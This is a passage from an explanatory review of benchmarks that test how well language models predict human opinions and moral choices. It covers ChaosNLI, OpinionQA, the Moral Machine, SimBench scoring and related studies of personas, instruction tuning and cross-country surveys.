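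The study tested 30 combinations of a model and a set of stories, each in two orders. In 26 of the 30, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or, if its choices didn't fit a ranking, the way they were inconsistent. But when each model's answers were averaged over all stories and orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the model's choices in any single set.

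AMCEs are averages too, so stable AMCEs don't show that a model weighs the attributes consistently. The stories in this study weren't about cars, so the problem may be larger or smaller in the Moral Machine dilemmas.

### Prompts that describe a country

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing a country in the prompt moves a model towards that country's preferences. They used MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries and recorded the probabilities a model gives to the two answers instead of a single choice, which preserves any uncertainty. A paragraph about the country's values had almost no effect. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the average distance from the countries' preferences was 0.452 with this paragraph and 0.454 without it.

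Having the model answer as six people with different backgrounds reduced the distance to 0.364. The researchers' own method reduced it to 0.346. For each country, this method combines answers from four personas based on the World Values Survey (young, middle-aged and older people, and a national average) with a running average of the model's earlier answers for that country. The method also brought the answers of the other six models in the study closer to people's answers.

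Little of this improvement seems to come from information about particular countries. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the distance by about 0.07 or more, but using the wrong country's profile increased it by at most 0.003. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that less extreme decisions lower the distance. Averaging over personas and earlier answers makes decisions less extreme whatever country the personas come from.

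The ranking of models also depends on the procedure. Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest from people of the seven models Dao-Sy and colleagues tested, at 0.849 before any correction, but it was among the closest open models in Ahmad and Takemoto's study. Dao-Sy and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and a different set of dilemmas, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

Extreme choices also make it hard for a model to reflect differences between countries. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) turned three of the Moral Machine's attributes into questions about whom a robot should help first. For example, a hotel robot has to choose whether to help three wheelchair users or one first during an evacuation. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 57,600 decisions in response to prompts set in the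 United States, China, Japan and Mexico, each written in the local language.

In the Moral Machine data, respondents from the US favour saving the larger group more strongly than those from Japan. A model that chooses the larger group 100 times out of 100 in both languages can't show this difference. Ng and Kasneci found that near-certain choices often erased the differences between countries. Adding examples of contrasting cultural norms to the prompt helped most consistently, while instructions to reason sometimes made the results worse. The robot questions ask whom to help first, which is a much milder decision than choosing who dies, so people might answer them differently from the originals.

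### Prompts that describe a person

Descriptions of individuals can cause the opposite problem by changing a model's choices too much. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to answer as one of 14 kinds of people, such as a woman, a very religious person or someone with a PhD. They compared the models' AMCEs with those of visitors who had the same trait.

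Conservative and progressive visitors to the Moral Machine made nearly the same choices, but GPT-4o's AMCEs for the two personas were 0.48 apart, the largest gap between any pair of personas it was given. It favoured people of higher status when given the conservative persona and people of lower status when given the progressive one.

The personas didn't reliably make GPT-4o match visitors more closely. Without a persona, its distance from visitors as a whole was 0.85. With one, its distance from the matching group was smaller for six personas and larger for eight, reaching 1.16 for progressives. GPT-3.5 was further from visitors without a persona, at 1.02, and came closer with 13 of the 14 personas.

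The models were told to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of the persona, not to estimate how such people had answered on the website. The differences between GPT-4o's political personas resemble the exaggerated party differences in OpinionQA, where instruction-tuned models also answered as individuals.

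## SimBench: the three datasets scored with one formula

In SimBench, a model has to forecast how a described group of people answered a question, whereas most of the studies in the previous section recorded which outcome the model itself preferred. Hu and colleagues released the first version in October 2025 and presented the final one at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. SimBench covers 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI, OpinionQA, the Moral Machine and, as a separate dataset, the Moral Machine's classic trolley problems.

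### Twenty datasets in one format

The other 16 datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality questionnaires, choices between gambles, and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues looked for datasets with many participants, a licence that allows redistribution, and multiple-choice questions that make sense on their own. The licence requirement excluded the General Social Survey, which Suh and colleagues had used to test their trained models. All questions are in English, even if the participants answered in another language, so that a model's language skills don't affect its score.

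Hu and colleagues tested 45 models in two ways. The population-level test covers each dataset's participants as a whole and has 7,167 cases, with at most 500 from each dataset. The group-level test has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. It uses five large surveys, including OpinionQA (984 cases) but not ChaosNLI or the Moral Machine.

A model's overall score is its average over all 13,510 cases. About 65% of the cases come from the five surveys, so the score mostly reflects how well the model predicts survey answers. ChaosNLI and the Moral Machine each supply less than 4%. Raising a model's Moral Machine score from −38 to 0 would raise its overall score by only about 1.4 points.

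According to the paper, each question appears once in the population-level test, with all participants' answers combined. But the paper's table lists 15 cases for the three trolley problems and 45 for nine questions about conspiracy theories. Both datasets record participants' countries, while three small datasets that can't be divided by country have one case per question. The most likely explanation is that each trolley problem appears five times, once for each of five countries. The 500 Moral Machine cases may therefore also concern visitors from particular countries.

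### Total variation distance and the SimBench score

SimBench measures errors by the total variation distance (TVD), the share of probability that a model puts on the wrong answers. For human shares p₁ to pₖ and model shares q₁ to qₖ, the formula is:

TVD = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

The sum counts every misplaced percentage point twice, once where the model has too much probability and once where it has too little, so the formula halves it. The TVD is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the model puts all its probability on answers nobody chose.

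Hu and colleagues preferred the TVD to the KL divergence because the KL divergence becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose. They also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for eight models, and its correlation with the TVD was 0.92. Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, the TVD ignores the order of the answers.

The SimBench score compares the model's TVD with that of the uniform baseline:

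score = 100 × (1 − model's TVD / uniform baseline's TVD)

In the umbrella example from the first section, 60 people chose "neither", 35 chose "it follows" and five chose contradiction. The two invented models would get these scores if this were the only question:

| Prediction | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% neither, 50% it follows, 5% contradiction | 0.15 | 47 |
| One third on each answer | 0.28 | 0 |
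| 98% neither, 1% on each of the others | 0.38 | −34 |

This version of the formula fails when people are evenly or almost evenly divided. If they split 34/33/33, the uniform baseline's TVD is only 0.007, so a forecast that is off by 5 points scores −650. If they split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the baseline's TVD for each question with its average over the whole dataset.

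Suppose a dataset contains only the umbrella question and the one with the 34/33/33 split. The baseline's average TVD is 0.145. A model with a TVD of 0.15 on the first question and 0.05 on the second scores −3 and 66, or 31 on average. Dividing the model's average TVD (0.10) by the baseline's gives the same result:

dataset score = 100 × (1 − model's average TVD / baseline's average TVD)

The same forecast for the umbrella question scores 47 on its own but −3 in this dataset, so a single question's score means little without the rest of its dataset.

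### How SimBench converts the three datasets

Every prompt tells the model that it is a group of individuals with shared characteristics and then describes the group. Instruction-tuned models write the percentage of the group that would choose each option. Base models receive a prompt that calls for one option, and the researchers read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter.

| | ChaosNLI | OpinionQA | Moral Machine | Trolley problems |
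|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 4,645 | 736 | 2,073 | 3 |
| Average answers per question | 100 | 5,339 | 4,601 | 17,720 |
| Population-level cases | 500 | 500 | 500 | 15 |
| Group-level cases | None | 984 | None | None |
| Standard description of the respondents | Amazon Mechanical Turk workers | From the United States | Users of the Moral Machine website | Users of the Moral Machine website |

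One ChaosNLI example describes two children in blue jerseys washing their hands in a bathroom, with the statement "Two kids at a ballgame wash their hands". In SimBench, entailment means the statement "must be true if the premise is true", and contradiction means it can't be true. The original annotators were asked whether the statement was "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect" given the text. SimBench's wording sounds more like a logic exercise, so a model could reasonably predict more "neutral" votes than the annotators gave. The prompt also doesn't mention that the annotators had passed a screening test and received training.

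A random sample of 500 questions would include about 165 αNLI questions, which ask which of two explanations is more likely. A ChaosNLI score in SimBench can therefore mix two tasks, and it isn't directly comparable with results for the MNLI questions alone.

SimBench keeps about half of OpinionQA's original questions. Its example question is about a household's financial situation and has four answers, from "live comfortably" to not having enough for basic expenses, plus "Refused". Santurkar and colleagues had left refusals out of their comparison.

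Including "Refused" as an option can make the uniform baseline much easier to beat, because the baseline then puts a fifth of its probability on an answer that almost nobody gives. On the gun question, the baseline's TVD is about 0.12 with four options and 0.26 with "Refused" as a fifth. If this were the only question, a forecast with a TVD of 0.10 would score about 16 without "Refused" and 62 with it.

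The OpinionQA prompt names the country but not the year, although the surveys ran from 2017 to 2021. A model therefore has to answer questions about household finances or the president without being told whether they were asked before or after the pandemic began. The prompts for several other surveys, including Afrobarometer, do give the year.

**The Moral Machine.** SimBench describes each dilemma in words and lists who would die. In the example, if the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills the woman and two elderly people inside it. The question is "Which outcome do you choose?", whereas visitors to the website saw pictures and were asked what the car should do.

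Each of the 2,073 dilemmas has at least 100 answers, whereas most possible dilemmas were seen by few people or none. SimBench uses responses from the 492,921 visitors who also answered questions about themselves, but it can group them only by country, so it can't test whether a model predicts the choices of, say, women or conservatives. The data on the classic trolley problems include more personal details, such as age and politics, but cover only three questions.

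### Results on the three datasets

Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has the highest overall score, 40.80. GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 follow with about 34.5 each. Most of the 45 models score below 20, and ten score below zero.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 40.80, which means that its error is about 59% as large as the uniform baseline's. In raw terms, it puts 19% of its probability on the wrong answers, compared with 35% for the baseline. Hu and colleagues write that this score puts the model's predictions closer to the uniform distribution than to the human answers. This doesn't follow from the formula, which doesn't include the distance between the model's predictions and the uniform distribution.

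The paper reports results on each dataset for the top five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens (pieces of text).

| Model | OpinionQA | ChaosNLI | Moral Machine | Trolley problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 45.8 | −38.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 66.3 | 46.0 | −56.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.3 | 40.9 | −47.7 | 59.1 |
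| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9 | 36.6 | −28.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 35.5 | −11.4 | 55.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error is about a third of the baseline's on OpinionQA and slightly over half on ChaosNLI. On the Moral Machine, the model's worst of the 20 datasets, its error is 1.38 times the baseline's, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time.

A model that avoided taking sides by forecasting an even split on every dilemma would score zero. To get these negative scores, the models must have predicted majorities that were too large or on the wrong side. Earlier studies found both errors in models' own choices, and asking for a forecast evidently doesn't remove them. The way SimBench normalizes its scores may also contribute to the negative results.

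### The "value-action gap"

Hu and colleagues notice that models do best on surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on tasks where people choose an action. These tasks include the Moral Machine and Choices13k, a set of choices between two gambles on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 5.5. The researchers see this as large-scale evidence of a "value-action gap", a term from earlier work on models whose stated values don't match their actions.

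The trolley problems are a counterexample, because they also come from the Moral Machine website and ask who should die, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher on them than on OpinionQA. The model also scores low on some tasks that involve no action, such as Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey in 18 countries (19.6), and ratings of jokes (−19.2). Visitors to the Moral Machine took no real action either, since they were clicking on pictures of imaginary crashes.

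The comparison also takes values and actions from different people. OpinionQA and the Moral Machine differ in topics and number of answer options too, and any of these differences could affect the scores. A better test would ask the same people what they value and what they would do, then compare a model's forecasts of both.

Hu and colleagues suggest that some of the other weak results occur because safety training makes models worse at simulating views they have learned to avoid. All five models score below zero on a questionnaire about manipulating others. But on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, GPT-4.1 scores 61.9 while the other four score between 25 and 29, so this difficulty varies by model.

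High scores may partly reflect results in a model's training data. Hu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the data are mostly in specialized file formats and a model would have to combine thousands of individual answers into percentages. This argument is weaker for OpinionQA, since Pew publishes the percentages itself and news outlets repeat them. Results for the famous trolley problems are even more likely to be in the training data. The scores are far below 100, so no model recalls the whole dataset perfectly, but models could still recall some results.

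### Probabilities or written percentages

SimBench uses different methods for base and instruction-tuned models. To check how much the choice matters, Hu and colleagues tested 13 instruction-tuned models from four families with both methods. Every model did much better when it wrote out percentages than when it was scored on the probabilities of the answer letters, which often gave scores far below zero. Meister and colleagues had found the same pattern on OpinionQA.

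This is a good reason not to score instruction-tuned models by their letter probabilities, but using a different method for them makes the comparison with base models harder to interpret. An instruction-tuned model in SimBench differs from its base version both in its training and in how it gives its answer, so a higher score could come from either.

### Instruction tuning and divided questions

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see where instruction tuning helps. They sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers and calculated the average change in score at each entropy level.

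Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and tuning lowered scores on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and the change in score was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages for groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the variation. A regression on individual questions, which also controls for model and dataset, explains only 17% of the variation in TVD.

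In that regression, moving from complete agreement to an even split lowers the TVD of base models by 0.25 and raises that of instruction-tuned models by 0.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the goals of training. Training to predict text heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people wrote, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible continuation. Later training rewards the responses that raters prefer, which encourages the model to concentrate its probability on one of them.

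A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the uniform baseline's TVD also falls as people become more divided, from 0.67 on a unanimous question with three answers to zero on an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often give nearly uniform answers, and such a model would do well on divided questions even with no information about them. The best base model in SimBench scores only 15.9 overall, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scores 1.2. Base models may predict some disagreement correctly, but their advantage on divided questions doesn't prove it.

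An entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. Many Moral Machine dilemmas are probably more divided than that, since even the strong preference for younger people appeared in only about 75% of choices. The average normalized entropy in ChaosNLI is lower, at roughly 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the part. If the overall pattern holds within each dataset, tuning should help on most ChaosNLI questions and hurt on many Moral Machine dilemmas.

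### Separating the benefit from the harm

Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's own prediction. The calculation has three steps:

1. Instruction tuning lowers the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by about 0.11.
2. With tuning held constant, an increase of 1 in the model's entropy goes with a score 15.60 points higher.
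3. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a loss of 1.74 points before rounding.

The effect of tuning that doesn't pass through entropy is a gain of 6.46 points. Adding the two gives the total effect:

6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72

The analysis controls for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of the human answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain of 6.46 points to models following instructions and understanding the described group better. They attribute the loss to predictions that are too concentrated.

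The analysis they call causal depends on strong assumptions. For example, a model's knowledge of the topic could affect both how concentrated its prediction is and how accurate it is. The gain of 6.46 points also includes the effect of writing percentages, which every tuned model did and no base model did. But tuning also helped two of the three models in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, where both kinds of model wrote percentages, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from tuning itself.

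### Training on human behavior

Further training does not always make predictions more concentrated. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict participants' responses in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. It scores 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Centaur's score rises as human answers become more divided, while the instruction-tuned model's score falls. At 8 billion parameters, the version trained on these experiments scores 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model and −0.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

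Training on survey results can have a similar benefit. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that models trained on OpinionQA matched the human distributions much better than models adjusted afterwards only by changing the temperature. Changing the temperature makes every prediction more or less even but can't move probability to the right answer. Training on questions about politics or COVID also improved predictions about misinformation and trust in institutions. However, training on a set of short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* affected how well the models wrote stories, told jokes and expressed empathy.

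*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Psych-201, a larger collection with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to participants' actual responses. Instruction tuning, training in reasoning and training on images all made models worse at predicting these responses than their base versions.

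The differences are small on average. Binz and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, however, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Tuned models also picked the participant's response less often, so overconfidence can't be the only cause.

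This seems to contradict SimBench, where all the best models are instruction-tuned, but Binz and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead of asking for percentages. Hu and colleagues also got very poor results when they read tuned models' probabilities. Both studies are consistent with tuned models being bad at producing human-like answers but better at describing how people answer. Psych-201 doesn't address whether newer models have also become worse at describing how people answer.

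### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models generally score higher. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models score −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, a gain of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. For Qwen2.5, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds 21 points to the instruction-tuned model's score but less than 5 to the base model's. However, the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters score almost the same.

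Reasoning before the answer made little difference overall:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to reproduce people's quick judgments, but the results for individual datasets don't clearly support this. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 18 points lower on the Moral Machine and 9 lower on the trolley problems, but 10 higher on the choices between gambles, where quick judgment should matter at least as much. Its ChaosNLI score hardly changes. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning slightly improved predictions on ChaosNLI, but they tested different models and took the predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters.

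SimBench scores also rise with scores on other benchmarks. The correlation is 0.94 for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and 0.48 for a set of competition mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on specialized skills. But with only eight models, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics, so the true correlations may not differ.

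### Losses on demographic groups

For the group-level test, Hu and colleagues selected questions on which demographic groups differ most. They compared each model's score for predicting a group's answers with its score for predicting the general population's answers to the same question. All five top models scored lower on groups, by 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 at the least and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at the most.

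The loss depends on the kind of group:

| Groups defined by | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These figures combine OpinionQA with surveys from Africa, Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, so the political result isn't specifically about Democrats and Republicans. The way the questions were selected probably makes the losses larger than they would be on a typical survey question.

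The table also doesn't show that models account for gender better than for religion. A model that always forecasts the population's answers, whatever the group, will lose little of its score if men and women answer alike, and much more if religious and non-religious people disagree. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the model's forecasts with a baseline that uses the population's answers for every group.

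Personal details helped even less in predicting individuals. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt, accuracy changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 in Cohen's d.

### Newer models

The models in SimBench date from spring 2025 or earlier, so its scores don't show what current models can do. More recent tests use other data and measures. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Across 29 areas, Chiron correctly predicted 50% of individuals' answers, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models.

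The difference was much larger for experiments, in which researchers compare groups of people who have read different versions of a text. Ye and colleagues had each model simulate the participants of studies it hadn't been trained on, then calculated Cohen's d for the simulated groups. The general-purpose models' estimates were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, and Chiron's by 0.22. Such errors can occur when simulated participants answer too much alike, because Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread of answers, so a very small spread turns a modest difference into a large d.

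To avoid this, Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on invented respondents whose answers had the same averages and spread as those in published experiments. The results suggest that general-purpose models' answers still varied too little in late 2026, at least when the models answered as individual participants. The results can't be converted into SimBench scores, which come from a single forecast of a whole group's answers.

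## Who answered, what was asked, and which moral and political opinions are covered

The table compares the three datasets. The licence entries come from Hu and colleagues, and so do the average numbers of answers for OpinionQA and the Moral Machine. Those averages cover only the questions that SimBench uses.

| | ChaosNLI | OpinionQA | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | US adults | Website visitors from 233 countries and territories |
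| Recruitment | Paid workers who passed a screening test | Random phone numbers and addresses | Self-selected |
| Dates | About a month, in 2020 or earlier | April 2017 to July 2021 | June 2016 to December 2017 |
| Demographic data | None | 12 traits, which define 60 groups | Country; for 492,921 people also age, gender, education, income, politics and religion |
| Answers per question | 100 | 5,339 on average | 4,601 on average, but few or none for most possible dilemmas |
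| Answer format | Three labels, or two explanations | Usually two to five options, plus "Refused" | Two outcomes |
| Kind of response | Judgment about a text | Report about oneself, including one's opinions | Choice in a hypothetical case |
| Language | English | English | Ten languages |
| Licence | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial use) | None stated; free to download | No formal licence; the researchers allow follow-up research |

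### What a good prediction requires

A model could predict responses to one benchmark well and to the others poorly, because each kind of response requires different information. To predict the votes on a ChaosNLI question, it has to estimate how readers might interpret a few short pieces of text (two for an NLI question, four for an αNLI one), and most of the relevant information is in the question. To predict how Americans describe their household finances, it needs facts about American households that the question doesn't contain. For a Moral Machine dilemma, it has to estimate how people weigh, say, a child who is jaywalking against an adult who is crossing legally.

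Hu and colleagues classify OpinionQA as self-assessment, in which people pick the option that describes them best. That suits the question about household finances, but many other questions are about the country, technology or the future. They classify the Moral Machine as decision-making, in which people choose what they would hypothetically do themselves. However, visitors to the site judged what a car should do. Someone might want self-driving cars in general to protect pedestrians and still swerve to save their own passengers, so the Moral Machine's answers are poor evidence of how people would act.

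Researchers need demographic data to find out whether a model with a good average score predicts some groups badly. With OpinionQA, they can check whether a model predicts Democrats' answers well and Republicans' answers badly. ChaosNLI lacks the data to show whether a model predicts the judgments of native English speakers much better than those of other annotators.

The dates matter most for OpinionQA. One of its questions asks whether racist remarks have become more common "since President Trump was elected". Trump has since won a second election, so a model that isn't given the date of Pew's survey could reasonably answer about the wrong election. Dates matter much less for ChaosNLI, because the meaning of a photo caption changes little in a few years.

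### How much of OpinionQA is about politics

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA's topics as ranging "from abortion to automation". They split some of its 23 broad topics, for a total of 40 narrower ones. The table groups these topics by subject.

| Subject | Topics, with number of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Government and foreign policy | Political issues 112, global attitudes and foreign policy 78 | 190 |
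| Race, gender and discrimination | Gender and sexuality 165, race 116, discrimination 62 | 343 |
| Economy and inequality | 94 | 94 |
| Other contested issues | Guns 73, climate 41, immigration 19, religion 12, COVID 7, abortion 4 | 156 |
| Everyday life | Relationships and family 114, jobs 67, community life 67, personal finance 45, self-perception and values 40, personal health 29, status in life 20 | 382 |
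| Science, technology and media | News, social media and privacy 198, science other than climate 119, companies and technology 107 | 424 |
| Other | The future 55, other healthcare 47, leadership 31, education 27, other crime and security 16 | 176 |

The totals add up to 1,765, more than the 1,498 questions, because a question can belong to several topics. The first four rows, which contain the political and contested subjects, therefore cover between 516 and 783 questions, or 34% to 52% of the dataset. The lower figure applies if all the overlaps are within these rows. By the same calculation, everyday life accounts for 8% to 26%.

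OpinionQA is a broad survey of American attitudes with a large share of political questions, but it has few questions on some of the most contested moral issues. Abortion, guns and religion have 89 questions between them, of which 73 are about guns and four are about abortion. Pew devoted one of the 15 surveys to guns and none to abortion or religion. Since every question counts equally in the alignment score, guns have 18 times as much weight as abortion. If a model went from a perfect match to the worst possible score on all four abortion questions, its overall alignment would fall by less than 0.003.

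Results for a single topic can also depend on very few questions. For example, the finding that two of OpenAI's liberal-leaning models were closest to conservatives on religion is based on only 12 questions, so two or three unusual ones could have produced it.

A question's topic also doesn't show what kind of answer it asks for. One gun question asks how many of the guns at home people keep loaded, which is a habit. Another asks how important it is for gun owners without children to warn visiting families about guns in the house, which is a view about responsibility. One question mentions abortion but asks only whether it will be legal in 2050. An opponent of abortion could well expect it to remain legal, so a model that answers this question as people do has predicted their expectations, not their moral positions.

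Many questions on divisive subjects are likewise about facts, although people's answers are related to their politics. For example, Pew asked whether Black people are treated less fairly than white people in stores and restaurants, and how much illegal immigration contributes to economic inequality. Other questions require a moral judgment, such as whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume, or whether growing human organs in animals takes technology too far. Santurkar and colleagues' topics don't separate moral questions from the rest, so a researcher who wants to test only moral opinions would have to sort the questions again.

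### Harm that nobody can avoid

The Moral Machine is much narrower. Someone dies in every dilemma, and visitors decide only who. This is one kind of moral question, the distribution of unavoidable harm, and many familiar ones are missing:

- **Honesty.** Nobody lies, breaks a promise or hides anything.
- **Fairness.** Nobody has to divide money, work or credit. Equal treatment is an issue in the dilemmas, but visitors couldn't choose it.
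- **Loyalty.** All the characters are strangers to the visitor, so nobody has to choose between a friend and a larger group.
- **Consent.** Nobody in the dilemmas has agreed to take a risk or been asked to. The choice between passengers and pedestrians comes closest, since passengers chose to get into the car.

Some of the preferences the site measures have little to do with established moral theories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used the choices of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas in a session to measure how often each person followed the principles of several ethical theories. It considered age, the number of characters and whether pedestrians were obeying the law, among other things. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories don't distinguish between people on those grounds. Six of the 13 dilemmas were designed around these three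 attributes.

Even within the ethics of self-driving cars, the Moral Machine's dilemmas leave out options that people may prefer. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, which reviews several surveys, reports that participants in one of them wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose this, since the car had no brakes. The survey also found that people's preferences depended on whether they knew the probabilities of the outcomes, while on the Moral Machine every outcome is certain.

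The classic trolley problems add one moral distinction, between killing someone as a side effect and using their body to save others. But in all three versions that Awad and colleagues used, someone again dies whatever the respondent chooses, and the person on the footbridge is not asked for consent.

A close match with the Moral Machine's answers therefore doesn't show that a model can predict what people think about a white lie or an unfair boss. The two abilities may well go together, but the dataset can't be used to test this.

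### Moral and political content in ChaosNLI

The name ChaosNLI comes from "Collective HumAn OpinionS", and these opinions are judgments about what a text implies or which explanation is more likely. Moral and political subjects come up only because the source texts mention them. The MNLI part, for instance, draws on government documents and magazine articles, so some of its sentences are about public policy.

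In one text, a group of men go out for a drink after work and see a tall blonde woman with "a fabulous face and figure" at the bar. The statement is that the men didn't appreciate her figure, and 56 of the 100 annotators chose contradiction. They judged what the text implies about the men's reaction, not whether it is acceptable to talk about a woman this way. People who disagree strongly about that could easily choose the same label.

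In one example from the instructions of Nie and colleagues, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess. Annotators chose between two explanations: a thief broke in, or her husband came home and closed the window. The accepted answer is the thief, because a burglary explains the mess better. To answer correctly, a model needs to know what burglars do, but not that burglary is wrong.

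Success on ChaosNLI is therefore not evidence about a model's values or its knowledge of other people's values. An annotator's political views might influence how they read a sentence about taxes, for example, but the dataset doesn't record those views.

### What none of the three datasets covers

**Political opinion outside the United States.** OpinionQA includes 78 questions on global attitudes and foreign policy, such as whether to limit the number of Chinese students at US universities, but only Americans answered them. The Moral Machine has respondents from nearly every country, and some reported their general political leaning, but it had no questions about political issues.

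All three datasets record which option people chose but not their reasons. Two visitors to the Moral Machine may both spare a child, one because children have more years to live and the other because the car would have to swerve to hit the child. A model can predict both choices without being able to explain either. SimBench has the same limit because it uses only multiple-choice questions that a model answers in one step.

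OpinionQA isn't designed to follow the same questions from year to year, so it can't show whether a model can reproduce shifts in opinion. This is true even though its surveys span four years and those of April 2017 and July 2021 both include questions about guns. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the World Values Survey to compare models with people from different periods and found that the models' answers matched contemporary opinion best.

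**People with several specified traits.** OpinionQA has no results for groups defined by more than one trait, such as women over 65. Researchers could calculate them from the individual survey responses, which include all the traits, but the groups quickly become too small. Four regions, two sexes, four age groups and six levels of education make 192 combinations. The smallest survey has 2,524 respondents, an average of 13 per combination, which is far too few for a reliable distribution. The Moral Machine has many more respondents with demographic data, but their answers are spread over millions of possible dilemmas.

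### Two datasets with answers from other countries

GlobalOpinionQA extends OpinionQA's method to other countries. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. SimBench lists 46,329 question-country pairs, which implies an average of about 18 countries per question.

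The questions also cover moral subjects missing from the Moral Machine, such as sexual behavior. One asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable. The model in the study, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, assigned that answer a probability of 0.8% when the prompt named no country. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model assigned 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians had chosen.

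Naming Russia in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to Russians' over the whole set of questions, so this example is not entirely typical. But it shows that a model can move in the expected direction and go much too far, as models also did with US political parties. The percentages alone would not reveal why, but the model's written explanation referred to traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality, which suggests that it relied on a stereotype.

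GlobalOpinionQA has a wider reach but less detail, because it combines all the answers from a country into one distribution. It therefore can't show whether a model captures how young and old Russians differ. On the dataset's page, Anthropic (2023) also warns that these surveys were not designed to evaluate language models and may not be a valid measure of them. The same caution applies to OpinionQA.

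*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more information about each respondent. It uses the International Social Survey Programme, in which research organisations in many countries ask the same questions, on a different subject each year. The full dataset has 481,629 respondents and covers ten subjects, including citizenship, religion, national identity and the role of government. Each subject comes from one survey, conducted between 2012 and 2021 in 25 to 39 countries. Most of the tests in the paper use a sample of 5,000 people and 555 questions.

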